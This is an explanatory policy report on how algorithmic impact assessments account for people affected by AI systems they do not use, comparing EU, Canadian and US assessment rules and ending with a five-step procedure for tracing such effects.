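# Representing Affected Non-Users in Algorithmic Impact Assessments

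## Who affected non-users are, and how impact assessment works

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured, usually written, examination of what an algorithmic system may do to people. An organisation carries it out before deploying the system and sometimes repeats it afterwards. AIAs are modelled on the environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's environmental effects that many countries require by law before anyone builds a dam, motorway or power station. Both exist largely for outsiders. The firm that builds a dam and the towns that buy its electricity can protect themselves by contract, but a farmer downstream has no contract with either. Without an assessment, the official who decides on the dam may never consider the farmer's losses.

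An affected non-user is a person who bears consequences of an AI system without operating it, applying through it or otherwise dealing with it. Users, operators and decision subjects are more directly involved. A user uses the system for their own purposes, as a driver does with a navigation app. An operator runs it for an organisation, as a police officer does with a camera. A decision subject is someone the system helps to make a decision about, such as a loan applicant. Patients and legal clients can also be decision subjects, and the professionals in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) worried about them when considering AI tools for their own work.

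Researchers have several names for roughly the same group of affected non-users. Value sensitive design, a method that builds human values into technology from the start, calls them "indirect stakeholders", people whom a system can affect without their interacting with it. Iden, Zwarg and Abdou (2025), in *Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies*, list the "involuntarily affected person" as a separate role from the provider and the voluntary user. One concern is that such a category has no clear limit. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, ask whether everyone is a stakeholder once an AI system faces the public. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that listing all indirect stakeholders can seem intractable, and recommends starting with the people most likely to be harmed and least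 likely to have had a say in the design.

These labels also describe a person's relation to one system at one time, so people can move between them. A passer-by becomes a decision subject when a street camera wrongly matches him to a wanted person and an officer approaches him. A woman bothered by the traffic that a navigation app sends down her street may use the same app on her way to work. A parent whom a neighbour reports to a child-welfare office becomes a decision subject without having applied for anything. A rough practical test is whether the organisation has a routine way to hear from the person, such as an account, an application form or a refusal letter that explains how to appeal. Decision subjects often receive at least such a letter.

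### Four kinds of affected non-user

Some systems process people who have no dealings with them. Live facial recognition compares the faces of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist, including people who are not on it. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page presents it as a real-time aid for officers looking for people on the list. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces at 43 locations in a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026, and made 122 arrests, about one for every 11,000 scans, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. In the London borough of Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's cameras in six months, and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). London's rail police scanned over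 500,000 faces, which led to one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, as Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

A decision can also affect the decision subject's family, dependants and sometimes neighbours. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a scoring tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The tool draws on mental-health, criminal-justice and education records, which sometimes cover several generations of a family, as Metcalf, Moss and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). A grandmother's old file can thus raise the score on a report about her grandchild. If the child then goes into foster care, she loses the child's company without ever having dealt with the system. Less dramatic tools also affect relatives. In *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating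 AI harms, a language model listed the people affected by an AI hiring tool and included the families and dependants of job applicants.

A third way a system can affect non-users is through traffic, prices and other things that many people's choices produce together. In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about sixty streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were sending bridge traffic through them. Each app had given its user a faster route and no driver had wronged anyone, but the combined traffic caused harm. Software that recommends rents can similarly affect a tenant whose landlord uses it and, if enough landlords do, tenants whose landlords don't.

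Finally, affected non-users include people who live near the equipment that runs AI systems. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI ran gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre, and residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood nearby, objected to the pollution. Their objection did not depend on what the model did or who used it. Economists call harms that one party causes and another bears externalities. Iden and colleagues complain that people have often overlooked or deliberately obscured them.

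### Why ordinary feedback misses them

Companies and public bodies can learn that something is wrong when people complain, testers run into problems, or customers leave. Each of these depends on a relationship that affected non-users don't have.

The Western Australian police commissioner told reporters that nobody had complained about the trial's nine incorrect alerts. Those nine people at least knew that something had happened, since each alert led to an encounter with an officer. Police say the system pixelated the other people's images and deleted them at once, which protects their privacy but also leaves them without a record to cite in a complaint. Marked police vehicles carried or stood near the cameras, so some passers-by presumably noticed and didn't mind. But a lack of complaints doesn't show whether people are content, unaware or unsure whom to write to.

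User tests have a narrower reach still, because the developer picks the testers. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system each had worked on. Of these, 32% said the system affected non-users and 11% said they had involved any. For the general public the figures were 28% and 4%. Typical end-users, by contrast, took part in 58% of cases. Teams that expected to affect a group did not involve it significantly more than other teams did. Outside input came mostly through prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which happen after the system's purpose is settled and the remaining questions are about things like the interface. Most respondents came from a paid survey platform, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is wide and ten follow-up interviews suggest a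 reason for it. One interviewee who had warned management of serious risks to a vulnerable group described the response as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

Affected non-users cannot send a market signal by leaving a product, because they don't use it. A resident of Leonia, for example, cannot uninstall an app from a stranger's phone.

### The environmental sequence

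This problem first arose in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study major actions that significantly affect the human environment before taking them. Other countries adopted versions of it, and a standard sequence of steps emerged. For a new motorway, the steps are as follows.

1. Screening. The agency decides whether the project needs a full study. Resurfacing an old road normally doesn't.
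2. Scoping. The agency settles which effects, places, people and alternatives the study will examine. A village that drops out here may not reappear.
3. Study of alternatives. The agency compares the motorway with other routes, with a railway perhaps, and with building nothing.
4. Draft. The agency publishes its provisional findings.
5. Comment. Residents, other agencies and campaign groups send in objections, corrections and evidence of their own.
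6. Final document. The agency revises the study and answers the comments.
7. Decision. The agency chooses and records its reasons. NEPA does not forbid a harmful choice, provided that the agency has studied and disclosed the harm.
8. Follow-up. Someone checks whether the predictions came true and whether the promised noise barriers exist.

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality wrote most of this into regulations in 1978 and withdrew them in 2025. US agencies now follow their own procedures, and not all of these require a public draft.

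In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) find both benefits and problems in the American experience with impact statements. The duty to respond to every comment opened up agencies that were used to deciding in private. It also became more burdensome. The comments and replies on a 1977 plan to store petroleum in a Texas salt dome filled fifteen pages, while one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. Because officials assessed effects piecemeal, the statements tended to become justifications for projects.

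### From NEPA to algorithms

In April 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University, applied the idea to software. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) took the NEPA statement as an example and proposed a process for public agencies that buy or build automated decision systems. Before committing to a system, the agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system, discloses the proposed system's purpose, assesses its likely effects on communities, and plans how outside researchers will get access. The public comments on the assessment, and anyone who thinks it deficient can then go to an oversight body or a court. The agency must repeat the whole process regularly, for instance every two years.

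Most of the environmental stages have a counterpart here. The study of alternatives has no stage of its own, although the early timing lets people argue against buying the system at all. That timing was a response to real cases. For example, the data company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted an assessment regardless of how an agency acquired its software.

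Three years later, *Assembling Accountability*, from the research institute Data & Society, compared assessment regimes in fields from the environment to privacy and human rights. It identified ten components that all of them share, including the event that triggers an assessment, the people who carry it out, the forum that judges it, public consultation, and redress. Several jurisdictions already had algorithmic assessments by then, but none dealt adequately with all ten components.

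### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

Borrowing from environmental impact assessments (EIAs) makes sense for two reasons. Harm from an AI system, like harm from a factory, often spreads across many people outside the transaction, each of whom may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. And in both fields, the party that wants the project usually knows most about it and writes the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues see a difference on this second point, because EIAs separate the developer from the regulator who passes judgement, whereas an agency that writes a privacy impact assessment also declares it adequate. This contrast is slightly overstated. Under NEPA, a federal agency that proposes its own project both writes the study and makes the decision, while commenters and courts provide the outside check. Both fields therefore share the weakness of self-assessment, though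 environmental law has had longer to find partial remedies.

The environmental method fits algorithmic systems less well when their effects have no fixed place. An assessor can draw a boundary around a motorway's route and consult the people who live inside it. Police cameras and data centres also have locations, so the method transfers fairly well to the people near them. A navigation app has no site, and it may send heavy traffic through Leonia this year and through another town after the next update. It is also unclear where the system itself ends. Reisman and colleagues did not want agencies to assess a spell-checker, but they also warned against definitions that cover only the profiling of individuals. Some predictive policing tools score places rather than individuals, so such a definition would miss everyone who lives in those places.

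Software also changes. Mehta and colleagues give the example of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models and adjusted to user feedback, so describing one part on one day would explain little about how the whole system behaved. They argue that developers should update documentation continuously. They are right that it should be kept current, but the updates they propose would draw largely on user feedback, and a continuous record of what users report would miss non-users just as much as a one-time record would.

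Harm to non-users is also hard to measure. There is no agreed unit for the harm that scanning does to a crowd, as there is for the amount of a pollutant in a river. Environmental assessors have had this problem too. Mehta and colleagues report that agencies often conflated effects on a community's life with effects on its economy, which were easier to define and got most of the attention.

### What counts as an impact

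Metcalf and colleagues think better instruments alone would not solve the measurement problem, because assessors construct the "impacts" they measure. Assessors compare the world with the project to an imagined world without it, on a scale the parties have agreed to use, and treat the difference as a proxy for harm. An EIA, for example, records a change in water quality, while the harm is a child's illness or a crop that nobody can eat. Constructed impacts can still be real, and institutions can hardly act without some such proxy. The danger is that the proxy stops reflecting what people experience, while everyone inside the process continues to manage it.

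Their starkest example is an assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which the company commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility in 2018. Under the right to security, the consultants recorded that accounts inciting violence might not be "identified and removed". The assessment did not mention the refugee crisis, although 650,000 Rohingya refugees had by then fled to Bangladesh and critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in the conflict. People without a Facebook account could also be victims of those who had one. In Allegheny County, the drift happened inside the tool, which predicts whether someone will report a child again or whether the authorities will remove the child from home. Reports depend on who chooses to report a family, and removals depend on what officials then do, so neither outcome captures abuse that nobody reports.

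Neither of these was strictly an algorithmic impact assessment, so they show how the drift can happen but not how often it does. In the more recent Western Australian trial, police divided nine incorrect alerts by 1.38 million scans to get an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation, and the choice of denominator changes the result greatly. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, so a single mistake there would have been an error rate of 0.0004% of scans, or nearly 7% of alerts. The group also objected that police scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever", an objection that applies whatever the denominator. Data & Society uses the term "specification dilemma" for the problem that a system can do harm by working exactly as intended as well as by failing. Error rates capture only the failures, so a passer-by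 whom the camera scans correctly and forgets counts as a success.

Assessors find it hard to know whether they have missed a harm because of a circular problem that Metcalf and colleagues call the assessor's regress. We find harms by making an assessment, and we judge the assessment by whether it finds the harms. More data does not solve this problem. Metcalf and colleagues think only a legitimate forum can, meaning an outside body with the power to demand changes. They argue that the forum needs a consensus among regulators, companies, independent investigators and the affected communities, since none of them sees enough alone.

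This seems correct about why self-assessment cannot certify itself. It is less convincing as a solution for affected non-users, because a consensus reflects only the views of the people who took part in it. Someone has to think to include the grandmother in Allegheny County before she can tell the forum which impacts its list omits.

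## What current rules require for people who do not use the system

Whether an assessment considers people who don't use the system depends partly on the law. The European Union, Canada and the United States all require some organisations to assess AI systems in writing. Their rules can be compared on six points: whether the assessor must identify non-users, whether it must consult anyone outside the organisation, at what stage it must do so, whether it must reply, whether the public sees the result, and who enforces the duty.

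The 1978 NEPA regulations required American highway agencies to do well on most of these, and no current AI rule requires as much. Current AI rules generally require assessors to think about affected people, but leave the assessors largely free to decide whether to talk to any.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Most of the systems relevant to this report fall under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as policing, border control, hiring, schooling, credit and welfare benefits. The Act separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use an Annex III system.

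The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires the deployer to describe the process that will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain. Point (c) of these six covers non-users, since it requires the deployer to identify the "categories of natural persons and groups" that the system is likely to affect.

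In law, "natural persons" means human beings as opposed to companies. A person need not use the system, apply through it or appear in its data to count. On a plain reading, a council that uses AI to help decide welfare claims should list both the claimants and the children who live on the money. Point (d) requires the deployer to set out the specific risks to each category. Because (d) builds on (c), a group the deployer leaves out under (c) gets no risk analysis and no remedy.

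Article 27 leaves a large gap by not specifying how finely the deployer must divide people into categories. Even "members of the public" is a category. The phrase "in the specific context" suggests that such a label is too broad, but the article contains no test for how specific a category must be.

It also covers far fewer deployers than its broad wording about people might suggest. It binds public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but it excludes critical infrastructure. A police force that scans a shopping street must therefore assess the effect on shoppers, but a supermarket that scans the same shoppers for known thieves need not. A city council that filters job applications with AI must consider whoever is likely to be affected, perhaps including applicants' families, while a private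 employer using the same software usually has no such duty.

Article 27 would not help residents of Leonia and Boxtown even if they lived in Europe. Annex III does not list navigation apps, and although it lists safety systems for managing road traffic, those fall within the infrastructure exception. A FRIA examines a deployer's use of a system, so it would not normally cover the turbines that power a data centre.

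A deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", including one the provider made. This is sensible for a tax office with forty identical branches. It is riskier for street cameras, because different people walk past them in each town, and the cameras in a second town may be on the way to a mosque or a clinic.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. A force that relies on an exception must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

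### "Could involve"

Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone. Consultation appears only in Recital 96, available in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no obligations. Under Recital 96, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations.

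Recital 96 only weakly encourages consultation. Deployers "could" involve affected people "where appropriate" and to collect information that the assessment needs, so a deployer that believes it already has the information has no reason to ask them. The environmental tradition also treats consultation as a way to collect information, but holds that people are owed it when a public body is about to do something to them. Recital 96 leaves out this second reason, though it helpfully extends the invitation to designing the remedies as well as listing the risks.

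The European Parliament's June 2023 amendments would have required larger deployers to notify stakeholders, involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. The assessment would also have covered foreseeable harm to the environment, which might have helped people near a data centre get their interests considered. Negotiators kept the assessment in the final text but dropped all of these requirements.

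Article 27 does not require consultation, so it also creates no duty to answer comments. The rest of the Act gives decision subjects somewhat more. Recital 93 mentions telling people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them and that they have a right to an explanation. This notice does not extend to people affected by a decision about someone else, such as the claimant's children.

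### Who sees a FRIA, and when the duty begins

The deployer sends its completed form to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator for AI products. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in a publicly searchable EU database. Police, migration and border authorities use a closed section of that database and don't have to enter the summary there. Banks and private insurers don't have to publish anything. So assessments of crowd scanning, which affects the most non-users, are among those that the affected people are least likely to read.

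Enforcement is also weak. Article 99 of the Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for some breaches, including breaches of deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not for a missing or careless FRIA. Each member state must set its own penalties for those. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can obtain the documents if their work requires it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents or obtain them from the deployer. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights and eight other campaign groups, objects that this extra step adds delay and weakens independent oversight. The amendment preserves any direct powers that a rights body already has under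 other laws, so its effect will vary by country.

The same regulation postponed the whole duty for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that date fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and does not change its design may therefore never write a FRIA for it. EDRi points out that this rewards those who release systems before the deadline.

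Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. That is a fair reason to give providers more time to prove that their products are accurate and secure, but a weaker reason to postpone point (c), because a council doesn't need a technical standard to record who lives with its claimants.

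### What data protection law adds, and whom it leaves out

Until then, the main assessment duty in Europe is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation must do a DPIA before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, for instance by monitoring a public place on a large scale. The duty applies to both companies and public bodies, so the supermarket with the cameras must do one.

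The GDPR has a firmer consultation requirement than the AI Act. Under Article 35(9), the organisation "shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives", but with wide exceptions: it must do so only where appropriate, and without prejudice to commercial interests, public interests or security. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities advised organisations to record their reasons if they don't seek these views or if they go against them. They suggested that asking might be inappropriate where it would reveal business plans or be disproportionate. No rule requires the organisation to publish the assessment or reply to the people it consulted. Data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 35.

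The difficulty for non-users is the term "data subject". It means a person whom the data identifies or could identify, which includes many people who never use the system. A passer-by whose face a camera scans is a data subject, even if the software deletes the image within a second. A grandmother whose old records feed Allegheny County's child-welfare score would also be one if European law applied there.

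The duty to seek views covers only data subjects, the people whose data the system processes. Systems often harm other people too, and the duty excludes them however badly they are affected. A woman whose street fills with cars diverted by a navigation app is not in the app's data, or is not there as a resident. A tenant whose rent rises because other landlords use pricing software and a family breathing turbine exhaust are also missing from the data. A refused applicant's daughter is a data subject only if the file mentions her.

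The risk that triggers a DPIA under Article 35 is a risk to "natural persons", not just data subjects, and the organisation's safeguards must take account of data subjects "and other persons concerned". A careful assessor may therefore consider the daughter, but the organisation has no duty to consult anyone other than data subjects.

The rules also have a badly placed exception for policing. When police process data to prevent or investigate crime, a separate directive applies instead of the GDPR. It requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing but has no equivalent of Article 35(9). A shopper scanned by a supermarket can claim that the company should have sought shoppers' views, but cannot use Article 35(9) to make the same claim against police who scan them outside.

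### Can one assessment stand in for the other?

Many deployers will have to complete both a DPIA and a FRIA. Under the original Article 27(4), the FRIA had to "complement" the DPIA wherever the two overlapped. Since the July amendment, a deployer may instead cross-reference the DPIA or copy parts of it into the FRIA.

EDRi and its partners accept that this can avoid pointless duplication, but they worry that deployers will declare that the DPIA covers everything and skip the FRIA. They argue that most organisations focus their DPIAs on data security, while some harm to fundamental rights comes from automation itself, a system's design, or non-personal data. They add that the usual DPIA methods may not suit identifying affected groups.

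As the rule is worded, a deployer may cross-refer to a DPIA only if the DPIA already meets the obligation in question. A DPIA that considered only data subjects has not identified everyone likely to be affected, so cross-referring to it should not be enough. But the deployer makes that judgement first, and a regulator may or may not review it.

A form that combines the two assessments can carry over the narrower idea of whom to consult. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from DPD en xarxa, a network of data protection officers in Catalonia, puts its item on people's opinions in the data protection part, under the heading "Opinion of data subjects". A conscientious official could consult the data subjects and reasonably believe that the consultation was complete.

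### The draft template and the argument over its length

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft FRIA questionnaire template, along with a draft explanatory notice on matters such as which deployers must do an assessment and when. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), which has no item on consultation, so any question about consultation would add to the statutory list.

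Deployers will have to use the AI Office's template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) once the final version is out. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, put out a template for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for comment. That template has less force, because organisations remain free to choose their own format for a DPIA, as Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* explains. Most deployers will never see a question that the AI Office leaves out of the FRIA template.

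The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), urged the Commission to hold meaningful public consultation while developing the template and to write guidance on how to conduct a FRIA. The Commission has done some of both, with two months of open feedback and the explanatory notice. It is also recruiting volunteer deployers to test the template on one of their own systems, and the AI Office intends to balance them by sector, size and country. The test should show whether officials can fill in the form. It will be less good at showing whether they have missed someone, because the people affected by these systems do not take part as testers.

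The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) argues for much stronger requirements. It says a FRIA must go beyond templates and checklists, and that affected groups should take part from the start, with the power to shape decisions and, if necessary, halt deployment. Its examples are RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that overestimated prisoners' risk of reoffending and whose use was hidden from them, and SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud system that mainly affected migrants and people with low incomes until a court found it incompatible with the right to privacy. Both cases support early scrutiny, but they give less support for a veto, because a court stopped SyRI. Even NEPA leaves the final decision with the agency. It would also be hard to decide which group should hold a veto.

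There is also a respectable case for keeping the questionnaire short. Recital 96 gives reducing deployers' administrative burden as one purpose of the template. A small town with one overworked data officer will give some thought to a four-page form but will fill in a forty-page one with the vendor's text. Long forms also favour large organisations, which have staff to complete them. Businesses have made this argument about the DPIA template. The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation on its Template* (2026) called the draft overly complex and duplicative, and said that it exceeded the requirements of Article 35 in several respects. Afep, the association of large French companies, was more positive. Its *EDPB template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) welcomed a common template as a way to harmonise practice across the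 EU.

The bankers' second complaint is the more serious objection to a question about consultation. If Article 27 doesn't require consultation, a form that required it would be making law. But a form can record whether consultation took place without requiring it. "Whom outside your organisation did you ask, and if nobody, why not?" can be answered in one line, and "nobody, for lack of time" would be a lawful answer. That answer would be on file when a regulator or an equality body asked for the assessment. The argument about length therefore has little bearing on this question, and applies more to demands for detailed analysis of every right of every group, which would take weeks.

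Fuller methods exist for deployers who want them. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traced the origins of Article 27 and set out elements of a model template two years before the Commission's draft. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written by ECNL with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, guides public authorities through an assessment in five phases. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) includes a section on participation for EU-funded researchers and notes that the advice is not official. None of these is binding, and the organisations that use them are probably those that would have consulted anyway.

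### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2019, the Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The assessment is a scored questionnaire that assigns a set number of points for consultation.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. The mitigation answers add up to at most 77, of which 10 come from four questions about consultation and 67 from 37 questions about data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. If it reaches 80%, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Writing R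 for the raw score and M for the mitigation score:

- final score = R, if M is below 61.6
- final score = 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more

The final score as a percentage of 169 then gives an impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

A department that consults nobody earns none of the 10 points for consultation, but it can still collect the other 67 of the 77 points, or 87%, which is above the threshold for the deduction. If its raw score is 90, or 53% of 169, it falls in Level III, "high impact". The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Any raw score from 87 to 99 drops from Level III to Level II with the deduction.

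The drop matters because the level determines what the Directive requires, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement. Departments have been able to let Level I and II systems decide without a person directly involved, but at Levels III and IV a human has had to make the final decision.

A department that skips consultation needs 62 of the remaining 67 points to earn the deduction, while one with full marks for consultation needs only 52. Consultation therefore affects the result only for a department whose other measures earn between 52 and 61 points. With fewer than 52, ten more points don't reach the threshold, and with 62 or more, the department already has the deduction and gets no further reduction for consulting the people affected.

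The consultation questions also cover people inside government. The government advises departments to prepare by gathering details of their consultation "with federal colleagues, clients or interest groups that represent clients or other partners". The only consultation required for every project is with the department's own lawyers, starting at the concept stage.

The tool's guidance defines "clients" as people "who are subject to the decision", so the term covers decision subjects but not affected non-users. The risk questions are broader, covering the rights, health and economic interests of communities as well as individuals, and the sustainability of an ecosystem. A department may therefore have to consider a neighbourhood's interests in the risk part, but then find that the people it might naturally consult include only clients and their representatives.

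Under one instruction, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This could harm people the department knows little about. The rule is prudent for mitigation questions, because it denies credit for a safeguard that may not exist, but on risk questions it means that a department that doesn't know how its system affects claimants' relatives records the lowest risk. The less the department has investigated, the more often this will happen.

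Canada does much better on timing and openness. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and must publish the final results on a government website in English and French. They also review it on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. The consultation questions cover the stage at which people were consulted, whether they raised concerns, and how the department will document and address their feedback. This does not require departments to reply to the people who gave feedback, but it gives those people a record they can cite. The Treasury Board's secretariat, itself part of the government, oversees compliance.

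### What the Canadian AI register shows

Publication only helps if people can find out which systems exist. In November 2025, Canada released its first federal register of AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions. They counted the answers in fields such as status and vendor, and hand-coded what departments wrote in the descriptions about data, procedures and human judgement.

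They classed 86% of the systems as internal tools for efficiency. The register's descriptions focus on technical capability and leave out much of the discretion, training and uncertainty involved in running the systems. They argue that this produces "visibility without contestability", where a citizen can learn that a system exists but gets little information to use in challenging it. They studied only the register as a document, so they can't show how the departments run these systems in practice.

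The fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's primary users, developer, data sources and results, but none of them is for the people the system affects. Calling a system "internal" can hide these people further, because the word describes who operates the tool. For example, software that helps an official sort immigration files is internal, even though a family abroad may be waiting for the outcome.

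The 409 systems in the register far outnumber the published impact assessments, but not every system needs one. The Directive applies to administrative decisions, and a program that translates memos or summarises meetings doesn't make any. The register also includes early projects that may not have reached the point of publication. Still, the comparison shows the limits of tying the duty to decisions, because a system can affect people without deciding anything about them. In Canada, such a system can appear in the register without an impact assessment.

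### American rules

The United States has no general AI assessment law, and its rules have been moving away from consulting affected groups. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to consult "affected communities" about AI that could affect people's rights. Its replacement, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, calls instead for feedback from end users and the public where appropriate. "The public" still includes everyone, but end users are the easiest for agencies to reach. An agency that surveys its own caseworkers partly meets the new requirement, though the same survey would not have counted toward the old one. The memorandum also requires an impact assessment before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, but agencies' own chief AI officers can waive the requirements, and the memorandum gives outsiders no right to sue.

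Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that would have required companies to assess AI that makes important decisions about consumers, such as on jobs or loans. The law did not require them to consult anyone. Its successor, SB 189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the assessment requirement with transparency duties, according to Aona AI, a vendor of AI risk tools. Telling a job applicant that an employer uses AI helps the applicant, but it doesn't help people the employer never contacts, whom an assessment might at least have mentioned.

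California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require many businesses to assess risks before using personal information in certain ways. A business may involve outsiders, including consumers whose data it plans to use and groups that represent consumers or others, but as in Recital 96, this is optional. The business doesn't have to publish the assessment, though regulators can demand it.

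The table compares the four regimes that bind public bodies. The American column describes the memorandum as the budget office issued it in April 2025.

| | EU: FRIA (AI Act) | EU: DPIA (GDPR) | Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | US: memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the assessor identify non-users? | Yes, if they are likely to be affected, but only certain deployers have the duty | Partly. The focus is on data subjects | Partly. Risk questions cover communities, but "clients" are decision subjects | Not as a separate group |
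| Must the assessor consult outsiders? | No. Recital 96 has only "could involve" | Yes, data subjects or their representatives, "where appropriate" | A project can earn the full deduction without consulting affected people | Yes, end users and the public, where appropriate |
| At what stage? | Assessment before first use; no set stage for consultation | Before processing begins | Assessment at the start of design and again before launch | Assessment before use; no single stage for feedback |
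| Must the assessor reply? | No | No. Guidelines advise recording reasons for going against people's views | No, but the department records how it will address feedback | No individual reply, though agencies should use the feedback |
| Does the public see the result? | A summary from public authorities, but not from police, migration or border authorities | No duty to publish | Yes, the final results | No general duty to publish the assessment |
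| Who enforces it? | National market surveillance authorities, from 2 December 2027 | Data protection authorities | The Treasury Board's secretariat | The agencies themselves and the budget office |

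## Finding the people a system affects without their using it

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to list the groups their system is likely to affect, but it contains no method for finding them. An official who thinks only of the people in the case files will list only applicants.

Software engineers have had much the same problem. According to *So who is impacted anyway* (Müller, Hussain and Grundy, 2022), an international standard on software requirements calls for identifying everyone with "a legitimate interest in a system", but doesn't define such an interest or suggest how to find the people who have one. The researchers interviewed seven software professionals about people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Each interviewee read a news story about Robert Williams, whom police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him, and explained how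 they would have found people like him in advance. Six of the seven thought the industry needed to do this better. The interviewees blamed customers' expectations, tight budgets and an engineering culture that puts building systems ahead of what happens afterwards. Most knew of no relevant standard or guideline. They mentioned general techniques such as personas, brainstorming and stakeholder interviews, though interviews can only include people the team already knows about.

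In the survey by Kallina, Bohné and Singh, far more teams expected to affect non-users than involved any. This is better evidence of how common the problem is than the interviews. Seven interviews are too few to show that, and a story about a wrongful arrest would make most people agree that overlooking someone is bad. The interviews are more useful for understanding the causes. Two analysts from more regulated industries said their customers already worried about privacy and fraud, which suggests that companies look for affected non-users when a rule gives them a reason to.

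### A procedure for tracing effects

Design research and environmental practice together suggest a search in five steps.

1. List what the system outputs or changes. Outputs include scores, alerts, routes and prices. A system can also change things without any output, for example by lengthening a queue or using a lot of electricity.
2. Follow each change through other people's behaviour. Someone acts on the output, other people adjust to what that person does, and the effects spread from there.
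3. Name the group at the end of each path, precisely enough that somebody could go and find its members. "The public" is too vague. "Parents who walk children to the primary school on the shortcut" is precise enough.
4. State how sure each link is, and on what evidence.
5. Record who was left out and why.

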